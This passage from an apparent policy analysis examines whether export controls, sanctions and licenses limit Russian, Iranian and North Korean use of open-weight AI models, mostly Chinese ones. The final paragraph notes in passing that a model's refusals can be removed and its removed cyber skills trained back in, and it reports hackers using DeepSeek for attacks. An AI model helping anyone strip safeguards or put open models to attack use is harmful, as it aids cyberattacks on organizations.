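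The limit of 2 trillion parameters would make little difference to what Iran and North Korea can use. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size needs thirteen 80 GB cards for its weights alone. DeepSeek V4-Pro is below the limit, and most Iranian and North Korean offices already could not run it. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Those would need 32 to 63 such cards. If the best models keep growing at this rate, Iran and North Korea may lack the hardware to run them even if their developers publish the weights.

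### Published weights in US law

US export controls generally do not apply to technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, including published model weights. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but it kept the exception for published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control.

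The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, and formally did so on 16 November 2026 in a new rule that covers chips, including chips used remotely. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a license is needed when a data center would give companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. At the speed of DeepSeek's V3 run, 750 chips could repeat that run in about five months, so the threshold does not rule out training a model of V3's size, although sanctions may forbid the rental anyway.

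US sanctions can bar an American company from doing business with Sberbank or the FSB, but they may not cover downloads of model weights. US embargoes generally exempt publications and other informational materials, and it appears unsettled whether weights qualify. Hugging Face, an American company, hosts Sberbank's models even though the United States placed the bank under full blocking sanctions in 2022.

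License terms are no more of an obstacle. Meta's Llama licenses require users to obey trade laws and forbid military use and espionage, but the FSB's contractor still planned to use Llama, and CopyCop's propagandists very probably did too. DeepSeek has released its recent models under the MIT license, and Alibaba has released many of its models under Apache 2.0. Neither license restricts who may use a model or for what. A developer could sue a user who broke its terms, but it would have to discover the violation and then persuade a Russian or Iranian court to enforce the license.

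### A US limit while Chinese releases continue

A ban on American open releases would barely affect the three states as long as Chinese developers kept publishing. The best open models are Chinese, so users who want the strongest one would lose nothing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS accounts for only a small share of use on Yandex's business platform, and Yandex's customers could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek. Persian developers who started from Llama and North Korean hackers who use Whisper would keep their copies.

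US limits on closed models in 2026 give some idea of how other users would react. In early June the government ordered Anthropic to keep non-Americans from using its two most powerful models, and Anthropic took them offline because it couldn't easily screen its users. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the episode increased interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 percent over the first half of the year. Most of that period came before the order, so price and the quality of the Chinese models probably explain more of the drop than the order does.

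An American ban could have an indirect effect if it persuaded Beijing to act too. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos are considered risky, China won't want them to be open either. Beijing has a reason to restrict such models whatever Washington does, because it worries about attacks on its own infrastructure, a danger the October draft cites.

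### Whether China would supply these states privately

If public releases stopped, China could give Russia, Iran or North Korea weights directly. No public evidence shows that it has given any of them the weights of a closed model. The nearest documented case is Sberbank's plan for joint AI projects with Chinese researchers. Bryanski's *Russia's Sberbank plans joint AI research with China as DeepSeek leaps forward* notes that Russia and China have long discussed working together on AI, including military AI, but that little is publicly known about how far their cooperation goes.

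The draft controls would make private supply easier for some countries. The Commerce Ministry promises extra help with exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for training, sharing technology and drafting rules. Russia signed the agreement to create that organization in July. The draft also doesn't count API access as exporting a model, so a Chinese company could sell Russian businesses access to a closed model while keeping the weights in China. That would be good enough for a bank's chatbot but not for the FSB's secret files. It would also suit Iran's ministries poorly, because they need models that keep working when the international internet is down.

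Military deliveries would officially face more obstacles. China's draft rules would ban exports of high-performance AI agents for defense and core government systems, and of certain AI tools for writing malicious code, according to Akin. The draft makes no public exception for friendly governments, though little could stop Beijing from secretly ignoring its own rules.

Chinese companies have reasons to hesitate before supplying models privately. Z.ai sells its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, and it could lose that business if the US government caught it supplying Iran. A state laboratory with no foreign customers would risk less, but its models would probably be weaker. China's government has less reason to help North Korea, whose hackers steal from companies all over the world, than to help Russia, which it treats as a strategic partner. Private supply is therefore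 most plausible for Russia, less so for Iran and least for North Korea.

Russian law could complicate such a deal. The rules on which models count as sovereign or national take effect in March 2027, according to Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad* (2026). Foreign components in a national model must have an open license. Weights that Alibaba supplied to Yandex under a private contract might not qualify, so Moscow might have to amend the law before Yandex could sell a model built on them as national. Private supply would also make Russia more dependent on China than public releases do, because Beijing could refuse the next version to Russia alone.

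### The costs of restriction and the reply to them

Opponents of restriction point out that most users of open weights have no connection to sanctioned states. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for more than half of open-model downloads worldwide, Thorbecke writes, and its users range from Singapore's government to university laboratories in poor countries. A partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that, among start-ups that pitch to his firm and use open-source AI, about 80 percent use Chinese models. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen would also face uncertainty about future releases.

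The Russia Program argues that Russian developers worry more about suddenly losing access to Western tools than about their price or quality, because they remember how quickly Western companies left in 2022. It proposes keeping strict controls on hardware for military use while letting civilians have language models. But once a model is published, its use can't be limited to civilians. The FSB's contractor chose Llama 2, which any Russian start-up could also download.

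Supporters of limits can answer that even a short delay helps against cyberattacks. If every developer waited six months before publishing, the best open model would be about nine months behind the frontier instead of three. Companies would have more time to fix flaws the new models can find, and ordinary users would still get the weights eventually. But the delay would work only if Chinese and American developers both followed it, and it wouldn't affect models that are already public. Ding and Anderson report that in October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries.

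Some Chinese developers have tried to limit the harm their open models could do. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber capabilities before publishing it, and Z.ai warned organizations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material about attacks from the training data is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk. Anyone who has the weights can train some of the missing skill back in. Because this takes more data, chips and expertise than removing a model's refusals, the need to retrain would hinder North Korea's hackers, who were still reading beginners' guides to machine learning in 2026, more than it would hinder Russia's intelligence services.
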